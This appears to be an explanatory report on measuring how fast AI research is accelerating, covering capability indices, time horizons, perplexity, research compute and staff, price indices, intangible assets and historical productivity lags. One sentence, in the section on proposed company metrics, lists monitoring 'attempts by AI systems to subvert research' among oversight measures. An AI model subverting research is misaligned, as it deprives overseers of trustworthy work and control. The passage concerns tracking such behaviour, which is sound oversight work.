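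One such fault is saturation, when models score so close to 100 percent that a benchmark can hardly distinguish them. Errors in the answer key can make this worse. If a benchmark's scores rose as steeply with capability as ARC-AGI's, but 10 percent of its answers were wrong, even a perfect model would score 90 percent. A model's estimated capability, based on that benchmark alone, could then be at most about 10 index points above the benchmark's difficulty. Harder benchmarks can correct this, but if they come late, the index may understate recent progress. Ho, Denain and colleagues also suspect that their method overestimates the difficulty of the newest benchmarks, because few models have done well on them yet.

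By contrast, developers can raise scores by tuning their models to do well on particular tests, which Epoch AI acknowledges can inflate the index. They can also publish only their best results, which Epoch tries to offset with its own tests and independent leaderboards. Tuning would look like faster progress only if it increased over time, because a constant amount would raise scores without changing their growth.

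Finally, one number can hide differences in what models are good at. When Ho, Denain and colleagues compared actual with predicted scores, some Claude models did better than expected on a coding benchmark and worse on one involving images. A company that redirected its research from images to code could therefore move up or down the index depending on which tests Epoch included.

### Time horizons

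The research organisation METR expresses capability as a length of time, which is easier to interpret. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) timed skilled people on a set of tasks and then tested AI models on the same ones. Their headline figure, the time horizon, is how long people take to do tasks that a model completes with 50 percent reliability, not how long the model works. OpenAI's o3 had a horizon of about 110 minutes, and the longest horizons had doubled roughly every seven months since 2019.

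The pace has since increased. METR's *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, from November 2026, puts the latest doubling time at about 3.6 months. That is a tenfold increase per year, compared with a little over threefold at the old rate.

A time horizon that doubles every 3.6 months is broadly consistent with the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). When Epoch launched the index, one doubling corresponded to about 5 points, so this rate would be about 17 points a year, compared with the 14 that Epoch finds. Their agreement is only modestly reassuring, because both measures rely heavily on tasks with clear right answers.

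Long tasks are also scarce. Anthropic reports that METR estimated Claude Mythos Preview's horizon to be "at least" 16 hours, the upper end of what METR could measure without new tasks. METR has since used harder tasks, on which public models reach up to 27 hours. New tasks allow METR to measure longer horizons, but they make new results harder to compare with old ones.

The time a task takes humans is also an imperfect guide to how difficult it is for AI. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026) reanalyses METR's data on 228 software tasks and finds that longer tasks are generally harder for AI, but the relationship has a kink between 2 and 30 minutes. GPT-4's time horizon was about 4 minutes, so part of the historical trend falls in this range, where the measure is least regular.

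To turn time horizons into effective compute, an analyst must also assume that the effect of compute on horizons stays constant. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* found that, within the Llama and Qwen families, the logarithm of the horizon rose roughly linearly with the logarithm of compute, with some levelling off at the top. Adjusting for how the developers had balanced data and model size improved the fit.

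### Perplexity as a yardstick

In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed measuring progress by a model's perplexity after pretraining but before any later training. He argued in an essay, quoted in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026), that developers could use this measure to compare models and to inform shared safety standards. Perplexity shows how well a model predicts text and is the exponential of the loss. A loss of 0.99 gives a perplexity of about 2.7, as if the model were choosing between 2.7 equally likely continuations at each step.

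OpenAI measures its models' loss on internal code that it keeps out of training. The loss was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and had fallen to about 0.76 by the time OpenAI's models began solving open mathematical problems, according to The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026).

Perplexity would have some advantages as the output measure in a growth account. It is calculated from loss, which scaling laws usually predict, so an analyst would not have to convert benchmark points into compute. Using private test material also makes it harder to train a model for the test.

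Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied in December. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, published Anthropic's own loss curve and called loss "an excellent research tool", but objected to using it alone as the basis for limits. It leaves out everything a model gains from reinforcement learning. The Japanese news site oaoage, in *Anthropic の研究* (2026), reproduces some of Kaplan's figures, which compare loss with the AECI, Anthropic's internal version of the ECI:

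| Model | Pretraining loss | AECI |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4o and o1 have the same loss, but their scores differ by more than 15 points. GPT-4.5 predicts text better than o3 but scores 12 points lower.

Kaplan also objects that a developer can shift the number by changing how it organises training or formats the test. Each company uses its own code, so outsiders can compare how fast the losses fall but not their levels. Another objection, which is more about policy than measurement, is that a cap on pretraining would push companies towards reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks may be more dangerous.

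Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* estimates how much progress perplexity doesn't measure. Among reasoning models with public weights, ECI scores at a fixed perplexity rose 52 percent as fast as the best scores overall, with a 95 percent interval of 35 to 75 percent. Ivanov is unsure whether this holds for the leading companies' private models. If it does, a growth account based on perplexity would miss about half the progress. It could miss a speedup entirely if AI helps mainly with reinforcement learning, for example by writing practice tasks.

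### Narrow and broad gains

Reinforcement learning works best when a computer can check the answer, as with many programming and mathematics problems. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) points out that METR's original tasks could all be checked this way. Rapid progress on them does not necessarily mean equally rapid progress on work that is hard to score, such as choosing a research direction or managing a project.

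Cunningham and colleagues distinguish narrow capabilities, which help AI improve algorithms, from broad ones, which raise economic output. AI needs only narrow capabilities to speed up its own development, so AI research could accelerate while most other work changed little. They concede that this distinction is oversimplified. Gains on checkable tasks would extend to much of software and mathematics, and a narrow system might discover a method that makes later systems more broadly capable.

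AI may also help with only some parts of AI research. Suppose two processes each account for half the cost of training a model, and AI makes one of them 10 times as efficient. The total cost falls to 55 percent of the original, so overall efficiency rises about 1.8-fold. Another tenfold improvement in the same process cuts the cost only to 50.5 percent of the original, a further efficiency gain of 9 percent. An analyst would see a large gain followed by a small one, even though AI kept improving its part of the work at the same rate.

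Separate indices for different subjects could help distinguish narrow progress from broad. Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI* calculates them using each benchmark's difficulty and slope from the general index. Every domain's scale puts Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, so scores in different domains show relative gains since those models rather than absolute skill. The comparison will be weakest for the subjects that benchmarks cover least. Ho, Denain and colleagues acknowledge that their benchmarks probably lean towards mathematics and reasoning, and that benchmarks in general are far from covering all economically useful work.

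## How well can the inputs to AI research be measured?

Anyone can look up a model's benchmark scores, but AI companies publish little about what goes into their research. Outsiders have to estimate the growth of research effort from staff counts, press leaks and stock-market filings.

### Researchers

Staff numbers are the easiest input to estimate. Total staff at the leading companies grew by a factor of 2 to 3 each year between 2023 and 2025, or 0.7 to 1.1 in log terms, according to figures collected by Cunningham and colleagues. If researchers account for 30 percent of research spending, as in the earlier worked example, staff growth contributes between 0.21 and 0.33 to the growth of effort. The difference of 0.12 between these two estimates is about as large as the error from leaving out internal inference.

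Total headcount includes salespeople and lawyers. If a company grows from 1,000 to 2,500 people while its research staff grows from 400 to 700, its headcount rises 2.5-fold but its research labour only 1.75-fold. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes a narrower count that leaves out business staff and people who build products on top of existing models. Companies also define "researcher" differently. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) uses the word for anyone in the research organisation, including project managers and people who build infrastructure.

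The quality of the staff can change too. If a company doubles its research team and the newcomers are half as productive as existing staff in their first year, research labour rises by 50 percent. In log terms, that is an increase of 0.41, compared with 0.69 for a full doubling. Economists usually correct for differences in skill by giving better-paid workers more weight. This works less well when companies are bidding for the same few people, because a researcher whose pay doubles after a rival's offer does no more research. Cunningham and colleagues ask companies for staff numbers by seniority, with researchers and engineers listed separately, so that an analyst could treat each group as a separate input.

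### Experimental compute

Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research and development compute in 2024. Only about 10 percent went to the final training runs of released models. The rest paid for experiments, synthetic training data, basic research and unreleased models.

Both numbers in that ratio are uncertain. The spending total comes from press reports about documents that OpenAI showed investors in September 2024, so it includes projections for the last months of the year. The reports gave $3 billion for training and another $1 billion for research compute, spread over "multiple years". Epoch assumed two years and doubled the research figure. Assuming one year would give a total of $4 billion, with final runs making up about 12 percent, while assuming three would give $6 billion and about 8 percent.

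Epoch also had to estimate the cost of the final runs. For GPT-4.5 it assumed 40,000 to 100,000 chips running for 90 to 165 days, at $1.50 to $3 per chip-hour. The low values together give a cost of about $130 million, and the high values about $1.2 billion.

Two Chinese companies, MiniMax and Z.ai, have since disclosed their research compute spending in order to list on the Hong Kong stock exchange. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, compared these figures with the estimated cost of the companies' final runs:

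| Company | Research compute spending | Share spent on final runs |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% |
| MiniMax, late 2024 to late 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% |
| Z.ai, mid-2024 to mid-2025 | $216 million | 12.3% |

The finding that final training runs take a minority of the money seems fairly secure, since it holds for companies of very different sizes. The exact shares are less certain. About 40 percent of MiniMax's estimated training cost comes from one video model that could have cost from $5 million to $51 million, and Z.ai's spending figure leaves out hardware it owns.

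These figures are shares of compute spending alone, but a growth account requires the share of all research spending that goes to experiments. Cunningham and colleagues cite an older estimate that researchers' salaries make up about a third of the cost of developing a model. If compute is the other two-thirds and 90 percent of it goes to experiments, experimental compute accounts for 60 percent of the total cost.

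Spending also differs from the amount of computation performed. Denain and Wu note that experiments use chips less efficiently than final runs do, because jobs fail and machines sit idle during debugging. If a company gets half as much computation per dollar from experiments as from final runs, experiments that take up 90 percent of spending perform 82 percent of the computation. A change in efficiency could distort the account. If AI agents keep the chips busier, the company does more experiments with the same hardware, and the gain will appear in the residual if input is measured in chips, or as more input if it is measured in computation.

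Growth rates are harder to find than shares. Epoch AI reports that OpenAI's spending on research compute was projected to rise from about $5 billion in 2024 to about $9 billion in 2025, a 1.8-fold increase. For 2026, Epoch AI has only a figure for all of OpenAI's compute, including what it uses to serve customers. That figure is about $50 billion, roughly three times the 2025 total. Computing capacity across the industry is growing about 3.3-fold a year.

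An analyst who weights staff at one-third and compute at two-thirds, and ignores internal inference, could defend very different estimates of how fast research effort is growing. If staff doubles each year and compute grows at the rate of OpenAI's 2025 spending, effort grows 1.9-fold a year. If staff triples and compute grows as fast as the industry's, effort grows 3.2-fold. Part of the gap arises because the first estimate uses spending and the second uses computation, and a dollar buys more computation each year.

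### Internal inference compute

The best public evidence on how much inference AI companies use internally comes from OpenAI's September 2026 report. By mid-August, the median member of its research organisation was using more than $600 of inference a day through coding agents, and the person at the 90th percentile was using more than $7,000. For every human workday, agents ran for the equivalent of 3.1 eight-hour days. Before June, the agents' total running time was less than the human staff's total working time.

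The report doesn't give enough information to calculate internal inference's share of research spending. It gives no total or average, and because usage is so uneven, the average could be well above the median. It values usage at the API prices OpenAI charges outside customers, which include a profit margin. It also covers most, but not all, agent use.

Estimates of inference's share of research spending depend heavily on guesses about how much inference staff use and what it truly costs. Suppose a researcher costs $2,000 per working day and staff account for 30 percent of research spending. If the average researcher uses $600 of inference a day at API prices and the true cost is half that, inference accounts for about 4.5 percent of research spending. If a tenth of the staff use $7,000 a day, everyone else uses $600 and the true cost equals the API price, the share is about 19 percent.

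OpenAI found larger growth in a separate report on how its departments use agents. Median use in research, counted in tokens (the small pieces of text that a model produces), was 56 times higher in June 2026 than in November 2025. How much this added to research effort depends on the starting level, which OpenAI did not give. If inference began at 0.02 percent of research spending, a 56-fold rise at constant prices would raise total effort by about 1 percent. If it began at 0.2 percent, the increase would be 11 percent, and at 2 percent it would be 110 percent.

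The worked example avoided this problem by keeping each input's share fixed. When an input grows this fast, its share changes within months. In the middle case above, inference's share rises from 0.2 percent to about 10 percent. An analyst who applied the final share to the whole period would credit inference with adding 0.41 to effort in log terms, when it added 0.10. Monthly spending figures would largely remove the error.

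Token counts ignore differences in model quality, while spending can rise simply because researchers switch to a more expensive model. On OpenAI's chart, daily spending by the median researcher was near zero in February, about $150 in June and about $600 by late August. Willison (2026) guesses that the last increase came when staff gained access to the model later released as GPT-6 Astra. If so, the increase may partly reflect a higher price per token and partly better work per token.

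The boundary between inference and experimental compute is also unclear. When an agent writes and launches an experiment, writing it counts as inference and running it counts as experimental compute. But generating synthetic training data also means running a model, and reinforcement learning includes a lot of inference, so two companies doing identical work could report different splits.

### Which price index?

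An analyst who knows only total spending can estimate effort by adjusting for input prices, though Cunningham and colleagues note that no ready-made price index suits AI research.

Suppose a company spends 30 percent of its research budget on staff and 70 percent on compute. The budget doubles over a year with the same split, while wages rise 10 percent and the price of computation falls 30 percent. Its algorithmic efficiency grows by 1.5 in log terms, and the return to research is one, as in the earlier example. The result depends heavily on the price index:

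| Price index | Change in index | Estimated growth of effort | Residual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wages | +10% | 1.8-fold | 0.90 |
| Consumer prices | +3% | 1.9-fold | 0.84 |
| Wages and compute, weighted by spending | −20% | 2.5-fold | 0.59 |
| Compute | −30% | 2.9-fold | 0.45 |

The third row is correct for this company. Using wages alone, as studies of older industries did, would inflate the residual by half. This error would be about the same every year, so it would not look like acceleration unless the price of compute began to fall faster or compute took up more of the budget.

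Even the right index needs the price of a unit of computation, which differs from the rental price of a chip. If a new chip rents for the same $2 an hour as the old one but does twice as much work, the price of computation has halved.

When chips are scarce and managers ration computer time, the market price of compute also understates what an extra hour is worth to the company, which economists call the shadow price. If compute in the earlier worked example were worth three times its market price, the weight of researchers would fall from 0.30 to 0.125, while the weight of experimental compute would rise to 0.75 and that of internal inference to 0.125. Effort would grow by 1.20 instead of 1.10, and the residual would fall from 0.40 to 0.30.

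OpenAI has published nearly direct evidence that chips are scarce. In August 2026 it restricted where staff could run its Astra model. In the following week, the chips allocated to reinforcement learning on Astra-class models fell by 59 percent, but work on other models took up about 85 percent of the freed capacity. Researchers evidently had other uses for the chips, though one week's figures are not enough to tell how valuable those uses were.

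Cunningham and colleagues suggest ways to estimate the weights without relying on prices. A company could give teams random amounts of staff and computing and compare their progress, but this would be expensive. Varying the amount of AI labour instead would be cheaper. The cheapest option would be to ask managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, with twice the compute, and with both. The answers would be opinions, but managers know what is slowing their teams down.

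### Why a rising compute share is ambiguous

Chan and colleagues propose that companies report the capital share of their research spending, meaning the percentage that goes to compute. The reasoning is that as AI takes over researchers' work, money should move from salaries to chips. But the share can rise for other reasons, as this invented company shows:

| | Staff | Compute | Compute share |
|---|---|---|---|
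| Starting point | $300m | $700m | 70% |
| AI agents replace a third of the staff | $200m | $800m | 80% |
| The company buys more chips for experiments | $300m | $1,200m | 80% |
| A chip shortage raises prices by 71% | $300m | $1,200m | 80% |
| Agents replace staff, and compute gets 42% cheaper | $200m | $467m | 70% |

The capital share reaches 80 percent in three cases, but AI replaces labour in only one of them. In the last case, AI replaces as much labour, but the share doesn't change. Chan and colleagues acknowledge this ambiguity and recommend reading the share alongside a breakdown of compute by use. The breakdown would distinguish the second row from the third, because internal inference rises in one and experimental compute rises in the other. It is far more useful for a growth account than the capital share, which combines the two inputs that the analyst most needs to separate.

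A falling headcount would be an unreliable sign of automation. Chan and colleagues expect that human labour may become more valuable before full automation, because people will still do the tasks that limit overall progress. A company that had automated most of its research might therefore still be hiring.

### What companies could report

Chan and colleagues propose 14 metrics in all. Several concern AI's abilities or its oversight, such as its performance on research tests, the rate of defects in its work, attempts by AI systems to subvert research, and the actions that they may take without human approval. The metrics most relevant to a growth account are these:

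| Metric | What is public | How it could mislead | Commercial sensitivity, according to Chan and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number and performance of researchers | Outside estimates of total staff | Companies can relabel staff or use contractors | Moderate to high |
| Compute by use | Epoch's estimates and a few stock-market filings | Companies can book agents' work as experiments | High |
| Capital share of research spending | Rough estimates for some companies | It rises when compute gets dearer | Moderate |
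| How researchers spend their time | OpenAI's breakdown of agent use, which omits human time | It misses thinking done away from the screen | Low to moderate |
| Gains in compute efficiency | Outside estimates | Larger training runs can look like better algorithms | Low to moderate |
| Staff views on AI's usefulness | Some company surveys | People misjudge their own speed | Low |

The time data would come from software that classifies a researcher's on-screen activity, such as writing code, analysing results or reviewing an agent's work. Chan and colleagues would treat a shift from doing research tasks to directing and checking AI as strong evidence of automation. The data would also show what share of the week each task takes, which is needed to calculate uplift.

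Time shares are still hard to interpret. Suppose a researcher spends 40 percent of the week programming, and AI doubles the speed of that work. If the amount of code and the hours spent on other work stay the same, programming falls to 25 percent of working time. If the researcher writes twice as much code instead, the share stays at 40 percent, and a time log would not show the change.

Cunningham and colleagues ask for information closer to what the account needs. They want companies to publish total research spending each year, the shares that go to staff, data, experiments and internal inference, and a price index that each company builds for its own inputs. They include data spending because hardly any estimates of it exist. They also ask for the training compute of models released since 2024, which would improve estimates of algorithmic efficiency.

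*Technical primer*, published by the UK government's AI Security Institute in November 2026, discusses what evidence would help governments and the public follow the automation of AI research. In *Preparing for Automated AI R&D*, the Institute for Progress, a US think tank, says it wants companies to share such information publicly and Congress to legislate for transparency. OpenAI says the law should require companies to publicly track their progress towards recursive self-improvement.

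Companies withhold the data mainly because of competition. A breakdown of compute would show rivals how much a company has and how productively the company uses it, and many companies stopped disclosing even the training compute of their models in 2024. Detailed pay data could cause resentment among staff. Chan and colleagues also warn that companies might understate automation because they fear government intervention. Companies are tempted to overstate it when they are recruiting staff or advertising AI agents, so the direction of the bias is hard to guess.

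Chan and colleagues suggest that companies report the most sensitive figures to governments in confidence. These might then be published as industry totals, but there are so few companies at the frontier that each could learn a good deal about the others by subtracting its own figures. Totals would also hide a speedup at a single company. Stock-market listings may reveal more, since listed companies must disclose audited accounts. Denain and Wu expect useful data if OpenAI, Anthropic and SpaceX go public. But MiniMax and Z.ai disclosed only their total spending on research compute, and a similar filing from a larger company would still not show how much it spent on internal inference.

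## How do unrecorded intangible assets distort the account?

Besides improving the models a company sells, researchers write internal software, assemble data and work out methods that the company will use for years. Economists call these lasting, non-physical assets intangible capital, and even perfect records of staff and computing would leave them out.

National accounts used to treat most spending on intangible assets as a running cost, like electricity. If a firm paid programmers to build an ordering system that would last ten years, statisticians recorded the wages but no new asset. In papers from 2005 and 2009, the economists Carol Corrado, Charles Hulten and Daniel Sichel argued that spending should count as investment whenever it brings returns in later years. This includes spending on software and research, but also on design, marketing and organisational capital, meaning the procedures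 and working arrangements that let a firm run well.

Their test changes both sides of a growth account, because the ordering system counts as an output in the year the programmers build it and as a capital input in every year the firm uses it. Official statisticians count only some intangibles as investment, mainly software and research. *AI as an Innovation in the Method of Innovation* (Bontadini, Corrado and colleagues, 2025) puts software investment in the United Kingdom at about 4 percent of market-sector output, but an account built on the lines of Corrado, Hulten and Sichel puts all intangible investment at about 15 percent. WIPO, the UN's intellectual property agency, estimates that intangible investment grew by 5.5 percent a year between 2020 and 2025, compared with 3.2 percent for tangible investment (Channels TV, *AI Boom Drives Intangible Investment to Record Level*, 2026).

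### The productivity J-curve

Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson (2021), in *The Productivity J-Curve*, worked out how these gaps affect measured TFP when a major new technology arrives. Firms that buy the technology also have to invest in data, training and reorganisation, and statisticians record little of that. At first, measured TFP is too low because people spend time building assets that statisticians don't count as output. Later, it is too high because those assets raise recorded output but statisticians don't count them as inputs.

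The error in any one year is approximately:

understatement of TFP growth = (share of missing investment × its growth) − (share of missing stock × its growth)

The share of missing investment is its value divided by recorded output. The share of the missing stock is the value of a year's use of the missing assets, divided by recorded output.

Take an invented economy with a recorded output of $1,000 billion. Its unrecorded assets lose 20 percent of their value each year and earn a return of 10 percent, so a year's use of $100 of them is worth $30. Firms raise their unrecorded investment from $10 billion to $40 billion over two years and then hold it there. The last three columns are in percentage points of growth:

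| Year | Missing investment | Missing stock | Effect of missing investment | Effect of missing stock | Error in residual |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $10bn | $50bn | | | |
| 2 | $20bn | $50bn | −1.0 | 0 | −1.0 |
| 3 | $40bn | $60bn | −2.0 | +0.3 | −1.7 |
| 4 | $40bn | $88bn | 0 | +0.8 | +0.8 |
| 5 | $40bn | $110bn | 0 | +0.7 | +0.7 |
| 6 | $40bn | $128bn | 0 | +0.5 | +0.5 |

In year 3, for example, missing investment starts at 2 percent of output and doubles, which lowers the residual by 2.0 points. A year's use of the missing stock is worth 1.5 percent of output at the start, and the stock grows by 20 percent, which adds back 0.3 points.

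Someone with only the official figures would report a two-year slump in productivity and then a surge, with a swing of 2.5 points between years 3 and 4, even if technology had not changed. On a graph, the cumulative error dips below zero and eventually climbs above it, which gives the J-curve its name. The distortion comes from the build-up of unrecorded assets. When unrecorded investment and the unrecorded stock grow at the same steady rate, their effects largely cancel.

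Brynjolfsson and colleagues corrected US TFP for intangibles connected with computer hardware and software, and their corrected level was 15.9 percent above the official one at the end of 2017. This error accumulated over many years, so it is a poor guide to growth in any one of them. The estimate is also rough because it relies on stock-market prices to value unrecorded assets. They reasoned that investors pay more for a firm with a lot of software than the software cost because other valuable assets come with it. But investors also pay more for market power, and sometimes they are too optimistic.

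The J-curve makes weak productivity figures hard to interpret. In *America's Unproven Productivity Boom, and the Cost of Misreading the Data*, Luck cites a Federal Reserve measure of TFP that removes the effect of working existing staff and equipment harder. This measure grew by just 0.07 percent in the year to early 2026. Growth that low is consistent with the bottom of a J-curve, but also with AI having done very little for productivity so far. Distinguishing between these explanations would require measuring the unrecorded investment.

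### The same problem inside an AI company

Brynjolfsson and colleagues wrote about whole economies. Applying their argument to a single AI company is an analogy that nobody has yet tested on a company's records.

Much of what an AI company's staff produce counts as neither an output nor an input in a growth account of its research. An unreleased model adds nothing to the public record, although staff may use it every day to write code or generate training data. A training environment, which is a set of automatically scored practice tasks for reinforcement learning, can serve several generations of models, and so can a carefully cleaned dataset. Staff also build agent tooling, the software that lets AI agents launch experiments, read the results and pass work to one another. As they work, they develop know-how, such as knowing which experiments aren't worth running, and much of it is never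 written down.

Suppose a company's algorithmic efficiency normally grows by 0.55 in log terms every six months, the same as the 1.1 a year used earlier. For six months, 40 percent of its researchers stop improving algorithms and build tools for AI agents. The tools then raise the whole team's research output by 25 percent for a year, until newer agents make them obsolete. To keep things simple, progress is proportional to research effort, and discoveries don't get noticeably harder over such a short time. The residual here is measured progress minus the 0.55 that the full staff would normally produce:

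| Six-month period | Researchers working on algorithms | Measured progress | Residual if nobody records the tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 100% | 0.55 | 0 |
| Building the tools | 60% | 0.33 | −0.22 |
| Using the tools | 100% | 0.69 | +0.14 |
| Still using them | 100% | 0.69 | +0.14 |
| Tools obsolete | 100% | 0.55 | 0 |

When the researchers finish the tools, the measured pace more than doubles, from 0.33 to 0.69. The tools themselves raise the pace by only a quarter, and the rest of the jump comes from people going back to their normal work. After the full two and a half years, the company's algorithms are about 6 percent more efficient than they would be if nobody had built the tools.

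A complete account would add the tools to output in the period when researchers built them, valued at the 0.22 of progress the company gave up, and then count them as an input while they were in use. The residual would no longer dip and jump. Research would still have been 25 percent faster for a year, but the account would attribute the increase to the tools.

Unreleased models produce a similar pattern. If the company skips one release while its research continues at the usual rate, outsiders will record no progress for six months and then 1.10 in the next six.

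A company that keeps moving more of its staff into building tools could look stagnant for quite a while, even while preparing for much faster progress. Google DeepMind's finding of no significant acceleration is compatible with this. But any disappointing result could be explained the same way, so the explanation shouldn't carry much weight unless someone can document the investment in tools. The records of researchers' time that Chan and colleagues propose would help, because they could show how many people had moved from algorithms to tools.

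### What national accounts can show

Official economy-wide data already include some of this investment. The published version of *AI as an Innovation in the Method of Innovation* (Bontadini, Corrado and colleagues, 2026) finds that software products and software research contributed half of the growth in US labour productivity between 2017 and 2024. Labour productivity grew by 2 percent a year over that period, 1.2 percentage points faster than in 2012–2017, and software also accounted for half of that acceleration.

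Their model splits the economy into an upstream sector that makes knowledge assets, such as software, and a downstream sector that uses them. In this model, software raises productivity in two ways, and the 2025 working paper quantifies both.

The production effect comes from software makers becoming more productive. It equals the software industries' TFP growth multiplied by their share of output. These industries make up about 6 percent of the US business economy outside farming, and their TFP grew by 5.6 percent a year, which added about 0.37 percentage points to national productivity growth.

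The use effect comes from workers having more software. It equals the growth of software capital per hour worked, multiplied by software capital's share of income. Software capital per hour grew by nearly 10 percent a year, and software capital earned about 7 percent of income, so the use effect added another 0.67 percentage points.

None of this measures the speed of AI research. "Software" here includes payroll systems and databases, and the software industries include newspaper publishers, because the official categories don't separate them. The use effect would rise if firms bought more copies of old accounting programs. Both effects concern output per hour across the economy, which can grow quickly while AI models improve slowly, or the reverse. The period also starts years before coding agents were in common use. Bontadini and colleagues treat the software figures as a sign that AI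 already matters for US productivity, but they acknowledge that further research is needed to establish whether advances in AI caused the pickup.

The software industries' own use of software makes up about a third of the use effect, and it is the closest item in these accounts to AI building AI. Any contribution from coding agents would be in that third, mixed in with every other program software companies run.

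### Has AI output really grown by 2,000 percent a year?

*Measuring the AI Economy* (Korinek and McKelvey, 2026), a Bank of Canada working paper, estimates that quality-adjusted US AI output grew by more than 2,000 percent in both 2024 and 2025. The estimate counts model training as investment in "model capital", extending the way national accounts already treat research, so it includes trained models as output.

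One estimate of spending on AI computation starts from the electricity used by US data centres, calculates how much computation it could power, and values that computation at the rental price of the chips. By this estimate, spending rose 2.4-fold, from $90 billion in 2024 to $219 billion in 2025. The estimate assumes that half of the computation went to serving users and half to research and training, because there are hardly any data on the split.

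The rest of the growth comes from adjusting for quality. For inference, Korinek and McKelvey tracked the cheapest model at each level of performance and found that the price per token fell by about 97 percent a year. Answers also became 2.2 times longer each year, so the estimated price of a given result fell by 94 percent. A dollar therefore bought about 16 times as much as a year earlier, and inference output grew 39-fold. For research and training, computation roughly tripled, and they assumed that algorithms became nearly three times as efficient, which gives 8.9-fold growth. The average of the two is 24-fold, an increase of about 2,270 percent.

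A rival price index gives a very different answer. In a preliminary draft, Bontadini, Corrado and colleagues (2026), in *Is Software Eating the World?*, divided the launch prices of leading models by their ECI scores and found that the adjusted price fell by 38.5 percent a year. Without the adjustment for capability, it fell by 24.5 percent. Here is how Korinek and McKelvey's estimate for 2025 would change with other inference prices, leaving their figure for research and training as it is:

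| Yearly fall in the price of inference | Growth of inference output | Growth of all AI output |
|---|---|---|
| 94% (Korinek and McKelvey) | 39-fold | 24-fold |
| 38.5% (Bontadini and colleagues, adjusted for capability) | 3.9-fold | 6.4-fold |
| 24.5% (Bontadini and colleagues, unadjusted) | 3.2-fold | 6.0-fold |
| No fall | 2.4-fold | 5.7-fold |

With the rival index, growth is about 540 percent instead of 2,270 percent. Part of the difference is that the two indices track different prices. Korinek and McKelvey follow the price of a fixed level of performance, which collapses as small, cheap models catch up with older large ones. Bontadini and colleagues follow the price of the newest models, which stay fairly expensive. A customer who is happy with last year's performance therefore saves more than one who always upgrades.

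The rival index rests on only 19 model launches, and the 95 percent interval for the yearly fall in its adjusted price runs from 14 to 56 percent. Dividing price by an ECI score is also questionable because the scale has no natural zero. GPT-5, at 150, counts as only 15 percent better than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, at 130. If Epoch had fixed the two models at 50 and 30 instead, GPT-5 would count as 67 percent better and the adjusted price would fall faster, even though the models were the same.

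Korinek and McKelvey caution that better benchmark scores may not translate into economic value. A more basic obstacle to detecting a speedup in AI research is that they applied the same rate of algorithmic progress, taken from the 2024 estimate by Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, to both years. Their figure for research and training would have been the same even if algorithms had improved twice as fast in 2025.

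### How the new accounting rules treat data and AI

Statistical agencies follow an international rulebook, the System of National Accounts, which has just had its first major revision since 2008. The new version takes account of changes such as globalisation and digitalisation, according to the UN ECOSOC resolution *System of National Accounts 2025* (2025).

The main change for AI is that data now count as an asset that firms produce. Under a draft chapter of the rules, the United Nations' *Digitalisation*, data qualify as a fixed asset if a firm uses them in production for more than a year. Data with a shorter life are treated as a running cost. Most firms collect their own data and never sell them, so statisticians are to value them at their production cost.

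The draft classifies AI systems as a special type of software and encourages countries to report them separately within the software total. Statisticians should also record training data separately from the AI program, since the data may have other uses. If a firm builds a database only to train one program and can't reuse it, statisticians may include the database's cost in the program's value.

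Early US estimates suggest that the new rule on data will change total growth only a little. Santiago Calderón's *Toward Economics Statistics On*, a paper from the US Bureau of Economic Analysis, estimates that counting firms' own data as an asset raises US economic growth by about 0.07 percentage points a year for 2002–2024. The breakdown of growth changes more. *The Impact of Capitalizing Data on Productivity Growth in the U.S.*, a companion paper by Santiago Calderón, Samuels and Garner, finds that the contribution of IT-related capital to growth rises by about a third.

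Rules like these would capture some of an AI company's missing assets, including its datasets and much of its agent tooling, but they would miss others. Bontadini and colleagues point out that the cost of reorganising work around AI remains outside the official definition of investment. Rented computing is another gap, because statisticians usually record the rent as a running cost even when a firm uses cloud computers to build its own AI model, which is a lasting asset.

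Valuing assets at cost creates another problem, which Coyle and Poquiz (2025) raise in *Making AI Count* for data and creative work. Generative AI is making both much cheaper to produce, so their cost is becoming a poor guide to their value. The same would apply to an AI company's training environments. If agents cut the cost of building one by 90 percent and the company builds ten times as many, its spending stays the same. Statisticians would then record no increase in investment unless they had a price index that reflected the lower cost.

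## Why did earlier general-purpose technologies show up late in productivity data?

Unrecorded investment is one of several reasons why a new technology can take years to affect productivity figures. Economists have studied this delay mostly in general-purpose technologies, which are used across the economy, keep improving and prompt further inventions. Steam, electricity and computers are the standard examples, and each took about four decades or more to have a large measured effect. Sytsma suggests that AI may follow the same course.

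### Steam, electricity and computers

James Watt patented an improved steam engine in 1769. Crafts (2004), in *Steam as a General Purpose Technology*, used growth accounting to estimate how much steam added to the growth of British output per worker. The estimates combine the effect of workers having more steam power with the effect of steam power becoming more efficient. They are in percentage points a year:

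| Period | Stationary engines | Railways | Steamships | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1760–1800 | 0.01 | | | 0.01 |
| 1800–1830 | 0.02 | | | 0.02 |
| 1830–1850 | 0.04 | 0.16 | | 0.20 |
| 1850–1870 | 0.12 | 0.26 | 0.03 | 0.41 |
| 1870–1910 | 0.14 | 0.07 | 0.10 | 0.31 |

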